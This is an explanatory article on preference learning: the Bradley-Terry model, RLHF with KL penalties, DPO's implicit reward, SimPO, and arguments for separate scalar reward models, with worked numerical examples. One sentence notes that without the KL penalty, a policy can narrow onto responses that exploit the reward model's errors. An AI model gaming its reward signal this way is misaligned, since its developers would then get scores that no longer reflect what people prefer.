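# Language models as their own reward models: implicit rewards and the Bradley-Terry assumption

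## Preference data, reward models and the Bradley-Terry assumption

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of chat assistants use these scores to train language models on human judgements, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores usually come from a second network, which developers train for that purpose and use while training the assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the second network is unnecessary, because a language model trained on preferences already contains a score for every response it could give. Whether they are right depends on what the scores are used for. Most work on the question starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns the scores of two items into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other.

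### Responses and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

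$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here −2.41), because the product becomes very small for long responses. For 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The last token of a response is an end marker, so the probabilities of all responses, of any length, add up to one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as such a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. A high probability means only that the response is typical of what the policy generates, not that it is good.

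Grades have to come from outside, mostly as preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a judge preferred (the "chosen" one) and which it didn't (the "rejected" one). The judge may be a paid annotator, another language model, or a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. Developers ask for comparisons because people find comparing responses easier than scoring them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference was, on scales of up to eight points, but according to Lambert, developers usually reduce the answer to chosen and rejected before training.

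Lambert stresses that the chosen response need only be better than the one it was compared with, so both may be wrong. Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusal from the pairs and nothing about subtle factual errors. But if the two responses are nearly alike, the labels get noisy.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength, and set the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, and the formula becomes

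$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt. Take three responses A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 |
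| B over C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 |

The odds are the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. Their logarithm, the log-odds, is exactly the reward gap. Gaps add up, so log-odds must add up along any chain of comparisons:

$$r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C).$$

This makes the model restrictive. If 73.1% of judges prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, then 88.1% must prefer A to C. A majority cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, is impossible because the log-odds around a closed loop must sum to zero. Conversely, if the log-odds add for every three responses, then there are scores whose gaps reproduce all the probabilities. One response gets the score 0, and every other response gets its log-odds against that one. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model fixes all 45 probabilities with nine free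 numbers.

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The added constant can be different for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot establish that a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 3 on another. The zero point is also arbitrary. *OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) reports average scores of 0.195 and 0.500 for two training methods and reads them only against each other, never as signs of success or failure. The comparisons do determine the scale, however, because doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the probability that the first response is preferred to the second from 0.731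 to 0.881.

### Fitting a reward model

To fit a reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the method of maximum likelihood. In practice they minimize the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss for a pair is 0.693 when the two scores are equal, 0.313 when the preferred response scores 1 higher, and 1.313 when it scores 1 lower. Training on a pair raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability that the current scores give to the wrong outcome, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. If 73 of 100 judges preferred A to B, and the scores were free to move,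 the fitted gap would be log(73/27), or 0.99.

Real preference datasets almost never have 100 judges per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare assistants. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, which is plenty for estimating one score per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. Separate scores also wouldn't help with a response that nobody has compared yet. Developers therefore need a function that predicts the score from the text, so that a judgement on one prompt informs the scores on others. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn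 the true preference probabilities in this setting as the data grow, provided that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a numerical representation of the text.

The usual choice for that function is a language model with a scalar head. A language model ends in a layer that turns its internal summary of the text so far, a long vector of numbers, into probabilities for the next token. A scalar head is a small linear layer that takes the same vector, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the results to produce a single number. It uses the vector at the last token, when the network has processed the prompt and the full response. Developers often start from a model that can already follow instructions, add the head, and train on the pairs to produce an explicit reward model. Lambert notes that they mostly go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

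### Two senses of "consistent with Bradley-Terry"

Any function that gives one number per response obeys the Bradley-Terry algebra. Suppose the score is the response's length in words divided by 100. Passing the score differences through the logistic function gives "preferences" that never form a cycle and whose log-odds add exactly. Such scores are consistent with the model by construction, which tells us nothing about people. Empirical consistency requires the probabilities to match the choices that judges actually make. Discussions of reward models easily confuse these two senses of consistency, but a proof of the first is no evidence for the second. Zhao is careful to say that using the model does not amount to claiming that human values are scalar or logistic, and that its merit is to supply a workable likelihood.

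Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions about annotators that is sufficient to derive the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between an annotator's biases toward two responses follows a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model, under particular distributional assumptions. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian one gives a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which log-odds do not quite add. If A is preferred to B 84.1% of the time, and B to C 84.1% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A is preferred to C 97.7% of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 96.6%. On these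 numbers, the choice of distribution seems to matter little, and the stronger assumption is that each response has a single fixed utility.

The assumption fails if, for example, 73.1% of judges prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C, perhaps because A and C differ in a way that comparisons with B don't reveal. No scores can match all three figures, but maximum likelihood still returns scores. With equally many judges on each pair, the best fit puts A about 0.46 above B and B about 0.46 above C, which predicts 61.4%, 61.4% and 71.7%. Each prediction is off by about 12 percentage points, even though the scores satisfy the algebra exactly. Measured preferences can depart from the assumption in this way, and Lambert counts failures of transitivity among the risks.

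### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well, though they do not let it chase the score freely. The standard objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt, with $\pi(y)$ as shorthand for the probability of response $y$ to that prompt, the formula is

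$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\, \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and grows large when the policy favours responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training programs sample some from the policy and average the log-ratio over those. The weight beta sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

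In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, which score 1 and 0 and which the reference model produces equally often. With beta set to 1, a policy that matches the reference model nets 0.5. One that gives the better response 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 minus a divergence penalty of 0.368, for a net of 0.532. Always giving the better response nets only 0.307, which is worse than matching the reference model. The best policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time, for a net of 0.620. If beta falls to 0.1, the best policy gives the better response more than 99.9% of the time. Adding a constant to both scores would change the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy would stay the same.

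Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to that data and preserves some variety in them. Zhao adds that without the penalty, training can narrow the policy to a small set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

### Three sources of scores, and one test

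In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) sort reward models by how they produce a judgement. An explicit reward model computes a score with a scalar head. The implicit reward is beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference model's probability of it, a formula that comes from solving the penalized objective for the reward. A generative reward model either generates a verdict as text or uses the probability it assigns to a verdict token, such as "Yes", as the score.

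Researchers compare all of these by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%, and the ceiling is usually below 100% because judges disagree. If judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, a reward model with those same scores would agree with only 78.1% of new labels, given equal numbers of each comparison.

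Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The misfitted scores in the example with the 60% preference put A, B and C in the right order, so no other scores could be more accurate, even though every probability they imply is wrong. Zhao therefore also asks for a calibration check. Among pairs to which the model gives a 73% probability, about 73% should go the predicted way. Sun and colleagues argue instead that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so the Bradley-Terry model is one option among several and an ordinary classifier can do the job. The right order is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for the penalized objective, where the scores are weighed against the KL term and their size matters. Doubling every score leaves the accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the trained policy as halving beta.

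## The case that a preference-trained policy is already a reward model

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution for any reward function, and Rafailov and colleagues base their argument on it. The solution gives the best policy for a given reward, and it can be inverted to give the reward for which a given policy is best. They conclude that one network represents both the language model and the reward, so developers can train it directly on preference pairs. The algebra is correct, but it supports less than their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", might suggest. A recent critique claims that the argument holds only for some reference models.

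### From reward to policy and back

Take a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The objective is an average, over the policy's responses, of the reward minus beta times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Both terms fit into one logarithm. With $r(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ as shorthand for the reward and the probability of $y$ on this prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

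The denominator on the right is positive for every response, but over all responses it does not usually sum to one. Its sum is the partition function $Z(x)$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL divergence depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the single best policy, and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the earlier example, with two equally likely responses, scores of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 1.859 and the best policy's net value is its logarithm, 0.620.

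The best policy therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales. Nobody can carry this out directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. That is why developers turned to reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead take logarithms and solve for the reward. In the same shorthand,

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

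The first term is the implicit reward. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the reward gap. In the gap, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\Big).$$

It also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.

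Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and beta is 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Best policy's probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Log-ratio of policy to reference | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

The third row sums to $Z = 2.793$, and $\log Z = 1.027$, so each log-ratio is the reward minus 1.027. The gaps between the log-ratios are therefore 1 and 2, the same as between the rewards, and someone who knew only the two sets of probabilities could work out that judges prefer C to A 88.1% of the time.

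The last step turns this into a training method. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its parameters by maximum likelihood. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\Big).$$

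This is the loss for an explicit reward model with the implicit reward in place of the scalar head's output. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Each training step then adjusts the policy to raise the chosen response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while both responses become less probable. As with an explicit reward model, the pairs that the current scores misrank most badly get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raised and lowered probabilities without this weighting, the model answered summarization prompts by repeating the word "when".

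The code for the loss in the DPO paper also returns the implicit rewards, but the paper's experiments tested the policy's responses rather than those rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model. This is good evidence that DPO works for training policies, but only indirect evidence that the log-ratios would grade other responses well.

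### One score for each class of rewards

Reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, belong to the same equivalence class. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all members of a class give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model. They also prove, without any assumption about how people choose, that all members have the same best policy under the penalized objective. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every term and their sum $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels.

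Their Theorem 1 assumes that beta is positive and that the reference model gives every response to every prompt a positive probability. Then every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. To find it, take any member of the class, compute its best policy, and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward. DPO therefore gives up nothing by restricting itself to rewards of this form. Any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model with finite scores also fit some implicit reward.

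Under the same assumptions, each class contains only one such function. If there were two, belonging to policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and differing by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y \mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero. In the example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and rewards of 10, 11 and 12 both lead to the implicit rewards −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. An explicit reward model could learn any of these versions, but only the last can be an implicit reward.

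The proofs also require $Z(x)$ to be finite. Bounded rewards guarantee this, but because a language model has infinitely many possible responses, a reward that grew fast enough with length could make the sum diverge. In the theorem, "some policy" means any probability distribution over responses, which a given network may be unable to express.

Conversely, any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the best policy for its own implicit reward. A model trained only on sonnets, or one whose parameters were changed at random, still has an implicit reward, and the differences in reward between responses still fit the Bradley-Terry algebra. An unchanged copy of the reference model has an implicit reward of zero for every response. The theorem therefore shows that a policy and its implicit reward are consistent by construction. Whether the rewards match people's judgements depends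 on the preference pairs and on how well training fitted them.

### What the score needs

First, the reference model must give a positive probability to every response that the score is to cover. If the reference probability is zero, the ratio is undefined. The optimal policy's probability is then also zero whatever the reward, so the policy contains no information about that response's reward. Ordinary language models meet this requirement because they give every token a positive probability at every step. Text generation programs often set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero, so the score should be computed from the full distribution. The policy's own probability must also be positive for the score to be finite.

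Second, computing the score requires the reference model, because the finished policy alone gives the probabilities but not the ratios. Using a different reference model changes the gaps. If the three responses in the table had equal reference probabilities, the same policy would imply gaps of 0.49 between A and B and 0.59 between B and C, instead of 1 for each.

The choice of reference model also matters before training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses in the pairs. That model was not available for one dialogue dataset, so they fine-tuned another on the chosen responses and used it as the reference. The derivation holds for both, as it does for any reference model that meets the first requirement, but a given policy's implicit reward depends on which one is used.

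Beta sets the scale of the scores, so an error in beta changes the predicted probabilities but not the ranking. If beta is taken as 0.5 instead of 1, the gap between C and A shrinks from 2 to 1, and the predicted preference for C falls from 88.1% to 73.1%. The original DPO experiments used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

Some later versions of DPO make it harder to know which reference model and beta to use when computing the implicit reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, and β-DPO, which adjusts beta from batch to batch according to the current reward gaps. These changes may produce better policies, but if the reference model changed halfway through training, the log-ratio against the latest version reflects only the training since that change. If beta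 varied, no single value converts the log-ratios into Bradley-Terry scores.

The third requirement is to compare only responses to the same prompt. The implicit reward leaves out $\beta \log Z(x)$, a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model's responses would get on that prompt, weighted towards the high end. So the score measures how good a response is relative to what the reference model would have produced. If every possible response to a second prompt has a reward of 10, the best policy on that prompt is the reference model itself, and every implicit reward is zero. Response C in the table has a reward of 2 but an implicit reward of 0.973. Sorting both prompts' responses by implicit reward would therefore place C above responses whose rewards are 8 points higher. A fixed threshold, such as accepting every response above 0.5, fails for the same reason.

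The policy alone does not determine the missing term, $\beta \log Z(x)$. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses give the same policy as rewards of 10, 11 and 12, but the term is 10 higher in the second case. Explicit reward models are not obviously better in this respect, because pairwise training does not determine their offset for each prompt either.

### Scores without a reference model

The reference model is a burden. According to Xiao and colleagues, it doubles the memory and the number of passes through a network that training requires. The simplest way to do without it is to score a response by its log-probability under the policy. For a policy that DPO or RLHF has trained perfectly, the equation for the reward shows what this score contains:

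$$\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

Within one prompt, beta times the policy's log-probability equals the reward plus beta times the reference log-probability, up to a constant. The reference term is high for stock phrases because they are common, and low for long responses because of their length. With beta raised to 5 in the example, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, so ranking by probability puts the worst response, A, first and the best, C, last. Their implicit rewards are −0.763, 0.237 and 1.237, which are still spaced exactly 1 apart.

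Plain log-probability is the right score in one unusual case, when the reference model gives the same probability to every string of tokens up to some maximum length. The reference model's log-probability is then a constant and cancels. But a penalty for moving away from that reference model would pull the policy towards random strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed to train the policy on a different score, the average log-probability per token:

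$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by length removes the largest distortion. A 10-token response and a 200-token response with probability 0.5 for every token have log-probabilities of −6.9 and −138.6, but the same average. The argument for the method is that a policy generates text according to its own probabilities, not according to ratios, so training should use a score that matches. In the account of *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a higher SimPO reward goes with a higher probability of generation, while DPO often breaks that link.

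This is strictly true only for responses of equal length. A response of 10 tokens with probability 0.4 each has an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, while one of 20 tokens with probability 0.5 each averages −0.69. The longer response has the higher average, but the policy is about 110 times more likely to generate the shorter one.

SimPO also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from the reward gap before applying the logistic function, to push the scores of chosen and rejected responses further apart. The outputs are then no longer Bradley-Terry probabilities, because the probabilities of each response beating the other don't sum to 1. With equal scores and a margin of 1, for example, both are 26.9%.

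The implicit reward can still represent preferences without the reference model. With finitely many possible responses, every equivalence class still contains exactly one reward function that is an average log-probability for some policy. But that policy is generally not optimal for the reward under any KL penalty of the usual kind, so the connection to the penalized objective is lost. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that average log-probabilities do not define a distribution that anyone knows how to sample from.

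In practice the loss may not make the responses worse. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO on two benchmarks of chat ability, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. A later comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct found much smaller differences. SimPO scored 30.0% to DPO's 28.9% on Arena-Hard, but its plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.5% to DPO's 24.6%. There is also evidence for keeping the reference model, because Liu and colleagues, whose work Xiao and colleagues summarize, found that without it a policy is prone to give a few tokens extreme probabilities and degenerate. These results all concern what the policies write and don't show which score ranks other responses more accurately.

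### Higher reward and higher probability

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, who also ran that later comparison, argue that the derivation of DPO conceals an assumption. In their account, DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the best policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the other one. Write $\delta$ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other, and $\Delta r$ for the reward gap. The closed-form solution implies

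$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

The condition requires this number to be positive. It fails when the reference model favours the wrong response too strongly for the reward to outweigh.

If a pair has $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$, a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.5, the reference model is about 20 times as likely to generate the worse response as the better one. The reward adds 1/0.5 = 2 to $\delta$, so the best policy has $\delta = -1$ and is still 2.7 times as likely to generate the worse response. The condition therefore fails, yet the implicit reward gap is 0.5 × (−1 − (−3)) = 1, which is the true gap, and the implied preference probability is the correct 73.1%. The identity holds even with a poor reference model because the ratio measures the change from that model. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution is valid whatever the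 sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and that RLHF's best policy also favours the worse response here.

Their remaining claim is that DPO would push on past this point while RLHF would stop. Suppose that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that 73.1% of labels favour the better response and 26.9% the other. The average DPO loss on the pair is then:

| Policy's $\delta$ | Implicit reward gap | Average DPO loss |
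|---|---|---|
| −3 (same as the reference) | 0 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.582 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 |

The loss is lowest at −1, which corresponds to the policy that RLHF is meant to produce. A policy that came to favour the better response would have a higher loss.

The proof in Yang and colleagues reaches the opposite result because it counts only the labels that the better response won. On such one-sided labels a larger gap always lowers the loss. That is equally true when the reference model ranks the pair correctly, so the same steps would disprove the equivalence in the cases where Yang and colleagues say it holds. The "only if" half of their theorem therefore fails, at least for labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues had already derived the correct relation two years earlier, as the common optimum of DPO and RLHF. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers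 the better response, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)} \Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta},$$

with no condition on the sign of anything.

One-sided labels are a separate problem. When a preference is unanimous, no finite reward gap is large enough to fit it. *SLIME* (2026) credits Azar and colleagues with observing that DPO's implicit reward then tends to infinity and the KL penalty stops having any effect. Azar and colleagues changed the objective to prevent this. Chen and colleagues add that most datasets have only one label per pair, which is no evidence of unanimity. The same loss also pushes an explicit reward model trained on the same labels to widen the gap without limit, so this problem does not distinguish DPO from RLHF either.

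When the reference model is poor, the policy can give the better response a higher implicit reward but a lower probability than the worse one. DPO's loss can fall a long way before the order of the probabilities changes. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly by probability only once the loss on that pair, computed using only the label that favours the better response, is at most $-\log \sigma(-\beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}})$. In the example, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.20.

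Their experiments fit this. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on a dialogue dataset and followed 1,000 of its training pairs. By the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by probability, although the loss had fallen steadily and most reward gaps had grown. Finished models did no better, with Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B each giving the chosen response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs from one validation set, or 54% and 53% respectively after correction for length.

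The reference model explains only part of the shortfall. Using the formula above, Chen and colleagues estimate that perfectly trained versions of these two models would typically have reached about 99%, or 97 to 98% with the length correction. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the calculation treats unanimous judgments as nearly certain, but they still leave a large shortfall that must come from training itself.

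It is harder to say how often the best policy would favour the worse response. Yang and colleagues put it at 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with beta at 0.1. But the average correction $\Delta r/\beta$ in their data is only 0.20, which means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would pick the better response only 50.5% of the time with a gap that small. Larger gaps would lower the share of pairs where the policy favours the worse response, but not to zero, because $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ has a standard deviation of 46.69. If it were normally distributed, a reward gap of 1 on every pair would still leave the share at about 37%. Much of that spread probably reflects length, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. This makes probability a poor guide to which response is better when their lengths differ.

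A poor reference model does hurt the policy's responses. Yang and colleagues deliberately weakened reference models by fine-tuning them on rejected responses, using 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 15% to 17%. Their method, which adds a margin to the loss so that the policy comes to favour the chosen response, scored 24% to 28%. This is a strong argument for the margin if the goal is a good chat model.

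The margin makes the policy less accurate as a reward model, because by Chen and colleagues' own equations the implicit reward gap then equals the true gap plus a margin that differs from pair to pair. In the example with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$, no policy with that reference model and beta can both favour the better response and have the right implicit reward. To favour the better response, the policy needs an implicit reward gap above 1.5, which implies that more than 81.8% of judges prefer that response, but the true figure is 73.1%. Chen and colleagues consider ranking by probability more important in practice, because users receive samples from the policy and not from the ratio. That is a good reason when the policy's job is to write, but grading existing responses involves no sampling, and the derivation supports using the ratio for that job.

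## The case for a separate reward model with a scalar output

The log-ratio between a policy and its reference model can express any Bradley-Terry reward, but training still has to find the right policy from a limited number of preference pairs. The main argument for an explicit reward model is that its function is easier to learn. Grading a response is often easier than writing one, just as checking a route through a maze is easier than finding one. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. An explicit reward model only has to grade, but a policy trained with DPO uses the same probabilities to grade responses and to write them, so it may also have to learn to write good responses from the same pairs.

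### Why the two routes should coincide

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examine why RLHF policies trained with a separate reward model usually outperform policies trained directly on preference pairs. This is puzzling because the reward model adds no information about what people prefer. It learns from the pairs, and its scores for new responses from the policy are only predictions. Fitting it can even lose some of the information in the pairs.

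Their first theorem makes the puzzle exact. Suppose that the explicit reward model and the policy can express the same scores, meaning that every score function open to the reward model is also the log-probability of some policy the network can represent. To keep the algebra short, set beta to 1 and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Both methods then minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of scores, so they find the same best fit, $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. RLHF goes on to look for the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy, which for a single prompt is

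$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y) - \log \pi(y)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The maximum is zero, at $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training already found. This result assumes perfect optimization, but it holds for any number of pairs, even if they cover few of the possible responses. Another theorem in the paper extends the equivalence to DPO, with the reference model included, provided that the policy network can express the best-fitting policies exactly.

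### Why a gap appears anyway

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce these conditions with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. Each policy and its reward model started from the same fine-tuned network and learned from the same set of about 93,000 human preference pairs. The reward model differed only in its scalar head. Both routes trained the policy with the same DPO loss. Offline DPO used the human pairs. In online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the explicit reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

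With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the difference stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues used less preference data. Both methods took the same number of training steps, so extra training did not explain the difference. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. The explicit reward model had evidently learned something from the preference pairs that the policy had not.

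Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations for the advantage of using a separate reward model. Nearly tripling the number of training examples barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come merely from additional samples making optimization easier. The advantage also persisted when one model wrote all the responses in the pairs, which is evidence against the explanation that reward models are simply better at using varied data. Both routes used the same form of penalty for moving away from a reference model. Swamy and colleagues concede that such factors may still contribute.

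One argument for a separate reward model is based on the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking a solution can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs to learn the right direction at every square. This difference is not enough by itself, because if the two networks can express the same functions, there are as many candidate rewards as candidate policies. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones.

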